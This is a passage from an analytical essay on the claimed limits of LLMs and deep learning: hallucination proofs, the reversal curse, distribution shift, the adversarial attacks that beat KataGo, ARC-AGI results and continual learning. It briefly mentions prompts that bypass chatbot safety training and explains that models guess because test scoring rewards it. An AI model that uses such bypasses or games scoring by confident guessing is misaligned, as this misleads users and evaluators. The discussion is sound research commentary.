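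The theorem doesn't explain this result, because addition is in TC⁰. As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, a model could in theory add all the numbers in parallel. The models that failed at seven numbers had not learned to do something that their architecture allows.

The restriction to TC⁰ applies to more than LLMs but not to all deep learning. AlphaGo Zero's network also had a fixed number of layers, and without its tree search it would be restricted in much the same way. Recurrent networks, which researchers used for text before the transformer, carry information forward from one token to the next, so they can track the cups for as long as the list continues. But they have to process tokens in order, which makes training slow on chips designed to do many calculations at once. Developers accepted the transformer's restriction partly because transformers train faster.

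The extra computation doesn't have to take the form of text, either. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that reason in a series of internal steps. One such model settled on an answer and later switched to another on 32% of multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 34% higher than on the rest. In 72% of the switches, the answer it abandoned was the wrong option that most resembled the question's wording.

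In the podcast interview, LeCun expected many systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, but thought their design would be "extremely different" from that of existing LLMs. OpenAI released its first reasoning model later that year, and it still wrote one token at a time. LeCun could fairly reply, as he said in the interview, that this is an inefficient way to search for an answer, but that is a weaker objection than his claim that LLMs cannot reason.

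### Facts learned in one direction

In September 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts (for example, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne). When the training sentences put the description first, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. GPT-4 had a milder form of the problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

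Next-token training explains the pattern. Training on a sentence that puts the description first adjusts the weights to make the name more likely after the description, but it doesn't make the description more likely after the name. The models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so they could handle the logic, and they failed only with facts stored in their weights.

LLaDA, the text diffusion model, is a useful comparison because it can use words from both sides of a gap. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Shen Nie and colleagues gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for the next line or the previous one. GPT-4o got 83% of the next lines right but only 34% of the previous ones. LLaDA got about 50% and 45%. It recalled fewer lines overall, but it did nearly as well in both directions and beat GPT-4o, a much stronger model, at going backwards.

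Developers can also keep next-token prediction and change the data. Olga Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on both the original text and reversed copies that kept names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. This largely removed the reversal curse in their tests. The curse is therefore a limit of training on text in one direction, and even an ordinary LLM can avoid it. People have a mild version of it too, since most find the alphabet harder to recite backwards.

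### Miscounted letters

In 2024 chatbots became notorious for claiming that "strawberry" contains two r's. An LLM typically receives the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as letters. It can learn how "berry" is spelled only from other text, such as a passage where someone has spelled it out.

Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which comes from the same base model and uses the same tokens, spelled out the word in a chain of thought and correctly counted one. So a model that receives tokens instead of individual letters can still count the letters if it can spell out the word before answering.

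Another solution is to give the network the letters. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, from December 2024, processes text as bytes and groups them as it goes along. In English text, bytes are the same as characters. The model beat comparable Llama 3 models by more than 25 percentage points on a test of spelling and letter manipulation, and performed about as well on ordinary language tasks.

The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, also causes some mistakes in arithmetic. Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse (2024) found that GPT-3.5 added long numbers much more accurately when commas forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right, as people do. An image classifier or a Go program has no tokenizer of this kind, so it cannot have this fault.

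### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers claim to have found limits that no redesign could remove. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers several proofs that LLMs will always hallucinate, or produce some fluent but false answers.

One proof uses a method called diagonalization. It starts with a list of models, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and a list of all possible questions, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s answer, and so on down the list. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

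The proof uses no fact about language, transformers or gradient descent, so it would work equally well for a list of Go programs or of the hybrids that Marcus recommends. It would also apply to human beings if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Mohsin and colleagues describe the result as "independent of architecture". The result has little bearing on real questions, because the proof uses made-up correct answers, defined so that every model on the list gets at least one wrong. It doesn't rule out a model that gets every capital city or drug dosage right. The made-up answers are also computable, so some program not on the list gets them all right.

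Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but their proof contains an error. It matches question k with model k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model is matched with only one question and still has only one guaranteed failure. Matching successive questions with models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on repairs the proof, because each model is then matched with infinitely many questions. The repaired theorem applies as widely as the first theorem.

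Another proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose an LLM made only finitely many mistakes on this problem. A programmer could put the correct answers to those cases in a table, use the LLM for all the others, and so solve a problem that Turing proved unsolvable. The LLM must therefore make infinitely many mistakes, but so must any other program that always answers yes or no. A model that may say "I don't know" can avoid false answers by declining the cases it can't settle.

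The remaining proofs concern memory and data. A model of finite size, like a brain or a library, cannot store an unlimited number of facts that follow no pattern. Mohsin and colleagues also calculate that a learner needs at least on the order of (m/ε²) log(m/δ) examples to learn m unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error rate of at most ε and confidence 1 − δ. If the examples contain no mistakes, this bound is too high, because after about m log(m/δ) random examples, a learner with enough memory has probably seen every fact and can memorize them. In either case, the difficulty comes from the facts themselves, which can't be worked out by reasoning, just as a person can't deduce a stranger's birthday.

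Their argument about long inputs is more specific to transformers. Standard attention divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens, so a relevant token needs a higher score to stand out as the input grows. The required advantage grows slowly, with the logarithm of the input length, and developers can reduce the problem by restricting attention to fewer tokens. This is a real drawback of a design choice, but it is far from proof that LLMs cannot work.

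### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, give a more practical explanation of hallucination. A good base model seldom makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but it has no pattern to learn from when a birthday appears only once in the data. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The calculation assumes that the model matches the overall distribution of its training text well. It doesn't assume a transformer or next-token prediction, so it would also apply to LLaDA.

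But they don't think hallucination is inevitable. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that LLMs keep guessing after post-training because most tests reward it. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model that guesses will score better on average than one that admits ignorance. Mohsin and colleagues also list such grading as a cause of hallucination.

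Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points from answering, so answering scores better than "I don't know" only if the model is more than 90% sure. The proposal works only if the model can judge its own confidence reasonably well.

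OpenAI's announcement of the paper compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Both are LLMs and got about the same share of questions right, but the newer one gave about a third as many wrong answers. The answers it did give were still wrong more often than right.

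## Do all deep networks need too much data and fail on unfamiliar problems?

Most of the faults in the last section shrink or disappear when developers change one part of an LLM. Two older complaints about deep learning don't depend on any of those parts. Critics say that deep networks fail on problems unlike the ones they trained on and need far more data than a person to learn the same thing. Researchers found both faults in image classifiers, game-playing programs and small text networks before anyone had built an LLM, so these faults are the best candidates for limits of deep learning as a whole.

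### A network that could copy only even numbers

Marcus's simplest demonstration of distribution shift dates from 1998. He described it in an interview with Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*. He trained small networks with a single hidden layer to copy binary numbers, so that given 1010, they should return 1010. All the training examples were even. The networks copied some even numbers they had never seen but systematically failed on odd ones.

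A binary number is even when its last digit is 0, so every training example pushed the last output towards 0. Nothing in the examples led gradient descent to connect that output to the last digit of the input. Given 1111, such a network returns 1110. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at interpolating (handling cases that lie among their training examples) and bad at extrapolating beyond them.

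The training examples fit two rules equally well. One is to copy every digit, and the other is to copy every digit but the last and then write 0. People prefer the first rule, perhaps because it is simpler or because they have copied things before. Designers can build the same preference into a network by making it apply the same weights to every digit. It then learns to copy odd numbers from even ones. Broader training also works. A present-day chatbot given a few of these pairs in its prompt copies 1111 correctly.

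Marcus could reply that copying is familiar to a chatbot trained on much of the internet. On his view, more data widens the range of problems a network can handle but doesn't change what happens outside that range. He told Hoffmann that an October 2024 paper by six Apple researchers had shown "basically" the same thing in LLMs. The researchers took school mathematics problems and changed the names and numbers, or added an irrelevant remark. One problem about a boy picking kiwis on three days mentioned that five of them were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total. Such remarks cut the accuracy of the weakest models by up to 65%, and that of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model and the newest system tested, by about 17%.

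### New combinations of familiar words

Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Researchers call this compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks for it with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands in simplified English. Given "walk left twice", a network has to write out the actions "turn left, walk, turn left, walk".

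Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks from scratch. When the training set was a random 80% of the commands, the networks got 99.8% of the rest right. In another test, the training set included "jump" only as a command on its own, but included the other verbs in many combinations. The networks then got only about 1% of the new commands containing "jump" right. When the test required longer sequences of actions than the training, their best score was about 21%.

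Five years later the same two researchers published a partial solution in *Nature*. They used gradient descent to train a small transformer, a standard kind of network with no symbolic component, on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented grammar. A word that meant a red circle in one task might mean "three times" in the next, so the network couldn't rely on memorized meanings and had to work them out from a few examples supplied with each task. In a test with invented words, it did about as well as people, who got 81% right, and it made similar mistakes. A version of the method also got more than 99% of SCAN's "jump" commands right, but it got every one of SCAN's longer sequences wrong. The network had learned the kind of recombination it had practised, which is still consistent with what Marcus says about extrapolation.

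LLMs solved the longer sequences in 2022. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 examples and a prompt that made it break each command into parts and handle them in order. The model got at least 99% right on every version of SCAN, including the one with longer sequences, where it got 16% with an ordinary chain of thought. The result is less impressive than it looks because people supplied the strategy, and SCAN had been online for years, so the model may have seen it in training.

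*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) concludes from research of this kind that compositional generalization "rarely emerges 'for free' under standard training". It notes that the variety of training examples can matter more than their number. It proposes that developers write down a field's concepts and rules and use them to generate exercises for small specialized models. Those models would still be deep networks, so if the proposal works, the fault lies in the usual choice of training data, which is much easier to change than the learning method.

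### Losing at Go to a weak player

KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player, also fails, and small size can't explain its failures, though it might explain those of the small networks from 1998 and 2018. KataGo learned by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, and has no connection with language models. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's mistakes. The opponent does not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into blunders. The same strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the opponent had never played, and human experts learned to use it without help from a computer.

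KataGo's developers trained it on positions of this kind, but Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: more training on the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a transformer in place of the usual convolutional network. They trained a new attacker against each defence, and each attacker won more than three quarters of its games.

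This failure supports the case against deep learning as a whole, because it occurs in a system quite unlike an LLM and persists when the architecture changes. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and the best defences only reduce the problem. Chatbot users also keep finding odd prompts that bypass the safety training.

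The KataGo result supports Marcus's diagnosis better than his remedy of hybrid systems. KataGo looks ahead with tree search, which makes it a hybrid by his own standard, and it still lost. The result also shows worst-case performance, because Wang and colleagues had to train an attacker against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. A human champion would probably lose this way once or twice and then see the trick. In ordinary play, KataGo meets positions it has never seen in almost every game and still beats everyone. So a deep network can generalize extremely well to most new cases and still have a few weaknesses that an adversary can find, and nobody has shown how to fix them all.

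### Whether gradient descent is to blame

These experiments show that networks fail but not why. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) proposes that the cause lies in gradient descent itself, which may often produce a "fractured entangled representation". The network stores one idea as several unconnected pieces (fractured) and mixes up ideas that ought to be separate (entangled). Such a network could give correct answers throughout its training data and still fail elsewhere, because each piece works only for its own range of inputs.

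Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A very small network drew each picture by computing a brightness for every point. The site showed several randomly altered versions, a visitor picked an appealing one, and the process repeated. After many generations, one line of networks produced a skull. Changing one weight in that network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a second network to draw the same skull. The picture was practically identical, but changing the second network's weights distorted the skull in ways that made no sense. They got similar results with the type of unit that most deep networks use.

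So two networks can behave identically but differ greatly inside, and ordinary tests would never reveal the difference. It is less clear that gradient descent is the cause. The second network learned one fixed picture, so nothing in its training distinguished a mouth from any other dark patch. The first descended from networks that drew many different pictures, and visitors kept choosing among variations. Image generators trained by gradient descent on thousands of faces develop separate internal controls for smiling, age and glasses. This suggests that variety in the training data can produce the neat structure that Kumar and colleagues attribute to open-ended breeding.

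Two later papers followed up on the experiment. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human visitors with a model that can interpret images. The skull network it examined was "not nearly as 'fractured'" as the one from gradient descent, but like that one, it had no separate controls for the eyes or the mouth. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used pairs of networks with identical outputs to test whether internal structure affects later learning, and reported that networks with unified, factored representations were better at retaining what they had already learned. Both papers study tiny networks that draw pictures. Kumar and colleagues point to signs of the same disorder in GPT-3, but nobody has shown that it explains the failures of large models.

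### How much practice a network needs

The complaint about data also predates LLMs. In 2017 Lake and three colleagues compared people with DQN, a DeepMind network that had learned to play dozens of Atari games. They concentrated on Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The human tester had practised for about two hours. DQN had trained on about 924 hours of play, nearly 500 times as much, and had replayed each moment about eight times. DQN scored less than 10% as much as the human. A later version reached 96% of the human score with the same amount of experience as DQN, but only 3.5% after two hours.

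The comparison is a little unfair, because the person already knows what ice, water and a bear are. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much this kind of knowledge matters by redrawing a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and keys no longer looked like anything familiar. The time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than twenty.

Better training methods have also closed much of the gap. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead before each move. It also learns more from each frame by predicting its own internal description of the next frame and immediately checking that prediction. After two hours of play per game, its average score across 26 games was about 190% of the human tester's, and its median was slightly above 100%. It did about as well as DQN had with 500 times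 as much data.

Scores varied widely between games, and a few in which the network far outscored the tester pull up the average. On Frostbite, EfficientZero scored only about 300 points, against about 4,300 for the human. It also had to train a new network from scratch for each game. Still, it started with no knowledge of things like ice or bears, and it matched a person who had that knowledge in more than half of the games. The huge amount of practice needed in 2017 was therefore mostly specific to DQN.

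For language, the gap is far larger. Researchers commonly estimate that a child has heard or read around 100 million words by age 12 or 13. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of models from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or about 270,000 times as many as the child.

Some of this extra data goes toward knowledge that no child acquires. Qwen3, for example, covers 119 languages and much of the world's law, medicine and programming. Developers also had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful, though that is changing, as a later section discusses. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, networks train on 100 million words or fewer. The best entry in 2023 did nearly as well on grammar tests as models trained on thousands of times as much text, but it went over its small collection many times and knew much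 less about the world.

Another reply is that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training for us, so an LLM's pre-training should be compared with the whole history of the human brain. This is partly right, but a human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, most of it unrelated to the brain, so it can't contain much specific knowledge. Evolution must have supplied largely a good way of learning, which is what the critics say deep learning lacks. Children also get a great deal of data from sight and touch that a count of text leaves out. But children born blind still learn to talk, so vision can't account for most of the difference.

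### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, including four of the six people who wrote the kiwi study, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many newspapers reported as proof that reasoning models don't reason. The team tested these models on four puzzles whose difficulty can be increased step by step: the Tower of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle, a river crossing and the rearranging of stacks of blocks. These puzzles are useful because the rules stay the same while the solution gets longer. Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

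On the easiest puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models were ahead on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began writing shorter chains of thought, though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes eleven, possibly because the internet contains fewer worked examples of river crossing.

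Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replied within days. He pointed out that the river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, so models had been marked wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Writing out every move for the largest Hanoi puzzles would also have exceeded the models' output limits. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

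His objections explain only some of the failures. A group led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela repeated the study that summer after fixing the problems he identified. Models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. But they still failed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at about eight disks, even though the 255 moves it requires fit easily within their output limit.

Meyerson and colleagues have since completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, using the voting harness described in the last section. Their models already had the rule for the next move, so the remaining difficulty was applying it a million times without error. The collapse on Hanoi in Apple's tests therefore mostly reflects accumulated errors, and only the river crossing puzzle gives much evidence that the models struggle with unfamiliar problems.

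### From 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests address unfamiliar tasks more directly than any of these experiments. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved.

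Deep networks trained without any text can solve some of these puzzles. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights, whereas large LLMs have hundreds of billions. It drafts an answer, then repeatedly revises it. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than several leading LLMs of the time. When trained on only 1,000 very hard sudokus, it solved 87% of new ones.

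Critics objected to how the network was trained. It learned from the example pairs of both the training and test puzzles, and from about a thousand rotated or recoloured variants of each, but not from the hidden answers. It also receives a label that identifies the puzzle. When Antonio Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the label with a blank, accuracy dropped to zero. So the network can't attempt a puzzle that arrives after training unless someone trains it again. Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that voting over a thousand variants of each puzzle added about 11 percentage points to accuracy.

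Retraining for each puzzle is legitimate, since the examples are there to be learned from. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, has no pre-training and uses gradient descent to learn each puzzle from scratch, using only that puzzle's data. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that it scores 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but they show that gradient descent can learn something from a handful of examples.

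LLMs then overtook all of these systems. ARC Prize reported that the leading commercial model in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, while the best entry in that year's low-budget contest scored 24%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games in which players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal for themselves. People can solve all of the games. The Decoder explains that the scoring rewards efficiency. The score for each level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the system took, squared and capped at 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for that level, so a system with a low score may still have completed a fair number of levels.

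*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores at launch. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cover the following months, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the latest record.

| Model, in order of result | ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard harness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (launch, March 2026) | 0.5% |
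| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

Some of the early failures had nothing to do with unfamiliarity. The harness used for GPT-5.6 Sol discarded its reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize older material when space ran out, which raised its ARC-AGI-3 score from 7.8% to 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for the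 test.

With a harness that preserves its reasoning in this way, Astra scored 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats the gap between this score and the 62.7% Astra scored on the standard harness as a reason for doubt. A later section discusses whether such results belong to the language model. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. More thinking before each move also made Astra cheaper to run, because it needed fewer moves. On the standard harness, it scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort.

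Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the state of play. Some developers have built this approach into a harness. Tycho, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, has a model write the game's rules as a program and test them before planning, and its reported score on the public games is 100%. Astra did something similar without anyone designing the symbols for it. That is evidence against the view that gradient descent can't produce symbolic reasoning, though Marcus might well take it as confirmation that symbols were necessary.

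It is harder to tell how unfamiliar the games still are. Opus 5 and Astra came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so their developers could have trained them on similar games without seeing the hidden ones. Guanghan Ning has a private set of puzzle games called Witness. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

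Hand-built harnesses have a more extreme form of the same weakness. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game using a harness made for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game using the same harness.

### Remedies in separate systems

Taken literally, the claims that deep networks can't handle new combinations and always need enormous amounts of practice are both false, but the counterexamples to each are different networks. EfficientZero learns an Atari game in two hours but can then play only that game. The Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC learn from little data but solve only puzzles. Astra can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, and it can do so many other things that it comes much closer to what people mean by general. It acquired that ability through the kind of training that needs the most data.

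No deep network has yet learned a broad range of skills from anything close to the amount of data a person gets, and every one that researchers have attacked persistently has turned out to make exploitable blunders. Both problems occur across architectures and training tasks, so they are stronger evidence against deep learning as people now practise it than any failure in the last section. They still don't prove that gradient descent is the cause. EfficientZero eliminated a 500-fold excess in data use that had existed six years earlier, and it still used gradient descent.

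How much the gaps matter for AGI depends on the work. A company has to pre-train a model only once and can then run many copies, so it may be able to afford training that takes a huge amount of data. Exploitable blunders are more serious where someone has a motive to look for them, as in banking or war. The need for data matters most in jobs where little data exists or where the required knowledge changes every month. In the second case, a model with fixed weights can use only the new information that fits in its prompt.

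## Can deep networks go on learning after training?

Employees usually get better at a job by doing it. An LLM that has done the same job for six months still has the weights it had on the first day, and it starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones unless the software around it has saved something from them.

The missing ability is called continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. In 2025 and 2026, the lack of it was probably the reason people gave most often for why AGI was not close. This explanation appeals to people who accept that current models reason well, because it accounts for how a model can outscore most professionals in an exam and still be a poor replacement for one.

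Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, gave the best-known version. He had spent more than 100 hours trying to get LLMs to do small jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated their work at five out of ten. The rating never rose, however much feedback he gave, and that bothered him more than the low score. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that an agent should be like an employee or an intern (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog). Karpathy thought such agents were about a decade away, partly because models lacked continual learning.

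Developers mostly stop gradient descent before release, partly because further training can erase a network's old skills and gradually reduce its ability to learn new ones. Researchers found both problems in networks unrelated to language modelling.

### How new training erases old skills

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums involving one until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 sums involving two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of the new training, to 1% five rounds later, and to zero by the fifteenth round. People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but they forget it gradually.

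A network with two weights can show why training on new data erases what was learned before. Suppose its output is a·x₁ + b·x₂, and it has learned to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1), using a = 1 and b = 1. It now has to learn to answer 3 when the input is (1, 0). Since x₂ is zero in the new example, b has no effect on the error, so gradient descent changes only a, which rises to 3. The network now gives 4 for the old input. Setting a = 3 and b = −1 would give both correct answers, and gradient descent would have found those values if training had alternated between the two examples. The network lost the first answer because training measured the error only on the second example.

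This forgetting can happen in any network that uses the same weights for many facts, whether it processes sums, pictures or sentences. It is hard to fix because sharing weights also allows a network to generalize. Several early remedies reduced forgetting by making the sets of units used for different facts overlap less, but French notes that networks with such sparse codes generalized less well.

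Alternating between old and new examples works much better, and developers do this in pre-training by shuffling the data. Alternating may help animals too. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8. When the experimenters switched back to 40 seconds, the rats showed no benefit from having learned that interval before. But rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly.

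Another method protects the weights that matter most. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed elastic weight consolidation, which trains the network on

loss = error on the new task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Weights the old task hardly uses can change freely, but as tasks accumulate, fewer weights remain free to change.

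The addition experiment probably exaggerates how badly an LLM would forget. French cites a 1993 study in which researchers first trained the network on a random sample from a field with regular patterns, and the interference disappeared. Pre-training gives an LLM a very large sample of that kind. How much a model forgets also depends on the type of further training. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found that, among models that had reached similar skill on a new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less than those fine-tuned on examples. Forgetting is still a nuisance, but developers can limit it if they have the old data and can afford to keep using it.

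### Losing the ability to learn

The second problem is less well known. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote, tested whether a network can learn its two-thousandth task as well as its first.

The experiment used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. This version had 1,000 classes with 700 pictures each, enough for about half a million pairs. Each task was to tell the two classes in a pair apart, for example cats from houses. The network trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 200 others. It then moved on to a new pair, keeping all its weights except those of the final layer. Since the tasks did not get harder on average, a fall in accuracy from earlier pairs to later ones meant that the network was getting worse at learning. The experiment did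 not measure whether the network remembered earlier pairs.

On early tasks the network got up to 88% of the test pictures right. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The 2023 preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, reports a fall from 89% to 77%. Guessing would score 50%. Many architectures and training settings gave a similar pattern, and some popular techniques, including the Adam optimizer and dropout, made the decline worse.

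The same thing happened to a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though the task had not changed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every attempt. Developers have also used the training algorithm, PPO, to train LLMs on human feedback.

Many units in the networks had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. A unit that outputs zero for every input has no effect on the error, so gradient descent does not change its incoming weights and the unit stays dormant. Other units had become near-duplicates. Both changes left the networks with fewer distinct features for learning anything new.

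Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, performs ordinary gradient descent but also resets a few little-used units as it goes. For each unit it keeps a running score:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × Σ|outgoing weights|

A unit with a low score contributes little to the next layer. The algorithm occasionally picks the lowest-scoring unit, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the reset doesn't immediately disturb the rest of the network. It then protects the unit from another reset while the unit learns. Resets are rare, and in one experiment a layer of 512 units had about one every 200 updates. With this addition, the network kept its ability to learn across 5,000 ImageNet tasks.

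Dohare and colleagues conclude that loss of plasticity is "not intrinsic to deep learning", but they also say that gradient descent needs a source of random variation to keep learning. The second claim looks a little too strong, because in their own ImageNet tests a simple penalty on large weights also preserved the ability to learn, without adding randomness. The penalty worked less well for the walking robot, where the network's weights became so small that the robot couldn't settle on a good way of moving.

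The experiments leave two gaps. All the networks were small, because a systematic study of LLMs would have cost too much. In a related test on handwritten digits, larger networks lost less of their ability to learn, though even the largest lost some. These results don't show how quickly a model with a trillion weights would deteriorate. Also, continual backpropagation does not solve forgetting and may make it worse, because the running score mostly reflects the last hundred or so updates. A unit that is essential to an old task but idle in the current one could be among the first replaced.

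Later researchers have treated these as separate problems. *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (2025) measures accuracy on each new ImageNet task and on the previous ten. It compares its own method with continual backpropagation, which favours new learning, and with generative replay, which protects old knowledge by training on imitations of earlier data. Other remedies for plasticity loss have been less dependable than the *Nature* results might suggest. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), every existing method tested for comparison lost plasticity on at least one benchmark.

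### Long prompts, notes and retraining

LLM developers mostly avoid both problems by leaving the weights unchanged and storing new information elsewhere. A long prompt can hold a whole project's documents and the conversation so far. A harness can let the model write notes to a file and read them the next day. It can also search a database and insert the relevant passages into the prompt (retrieval). Developers can also train a new version every few months, mixing new data with old.

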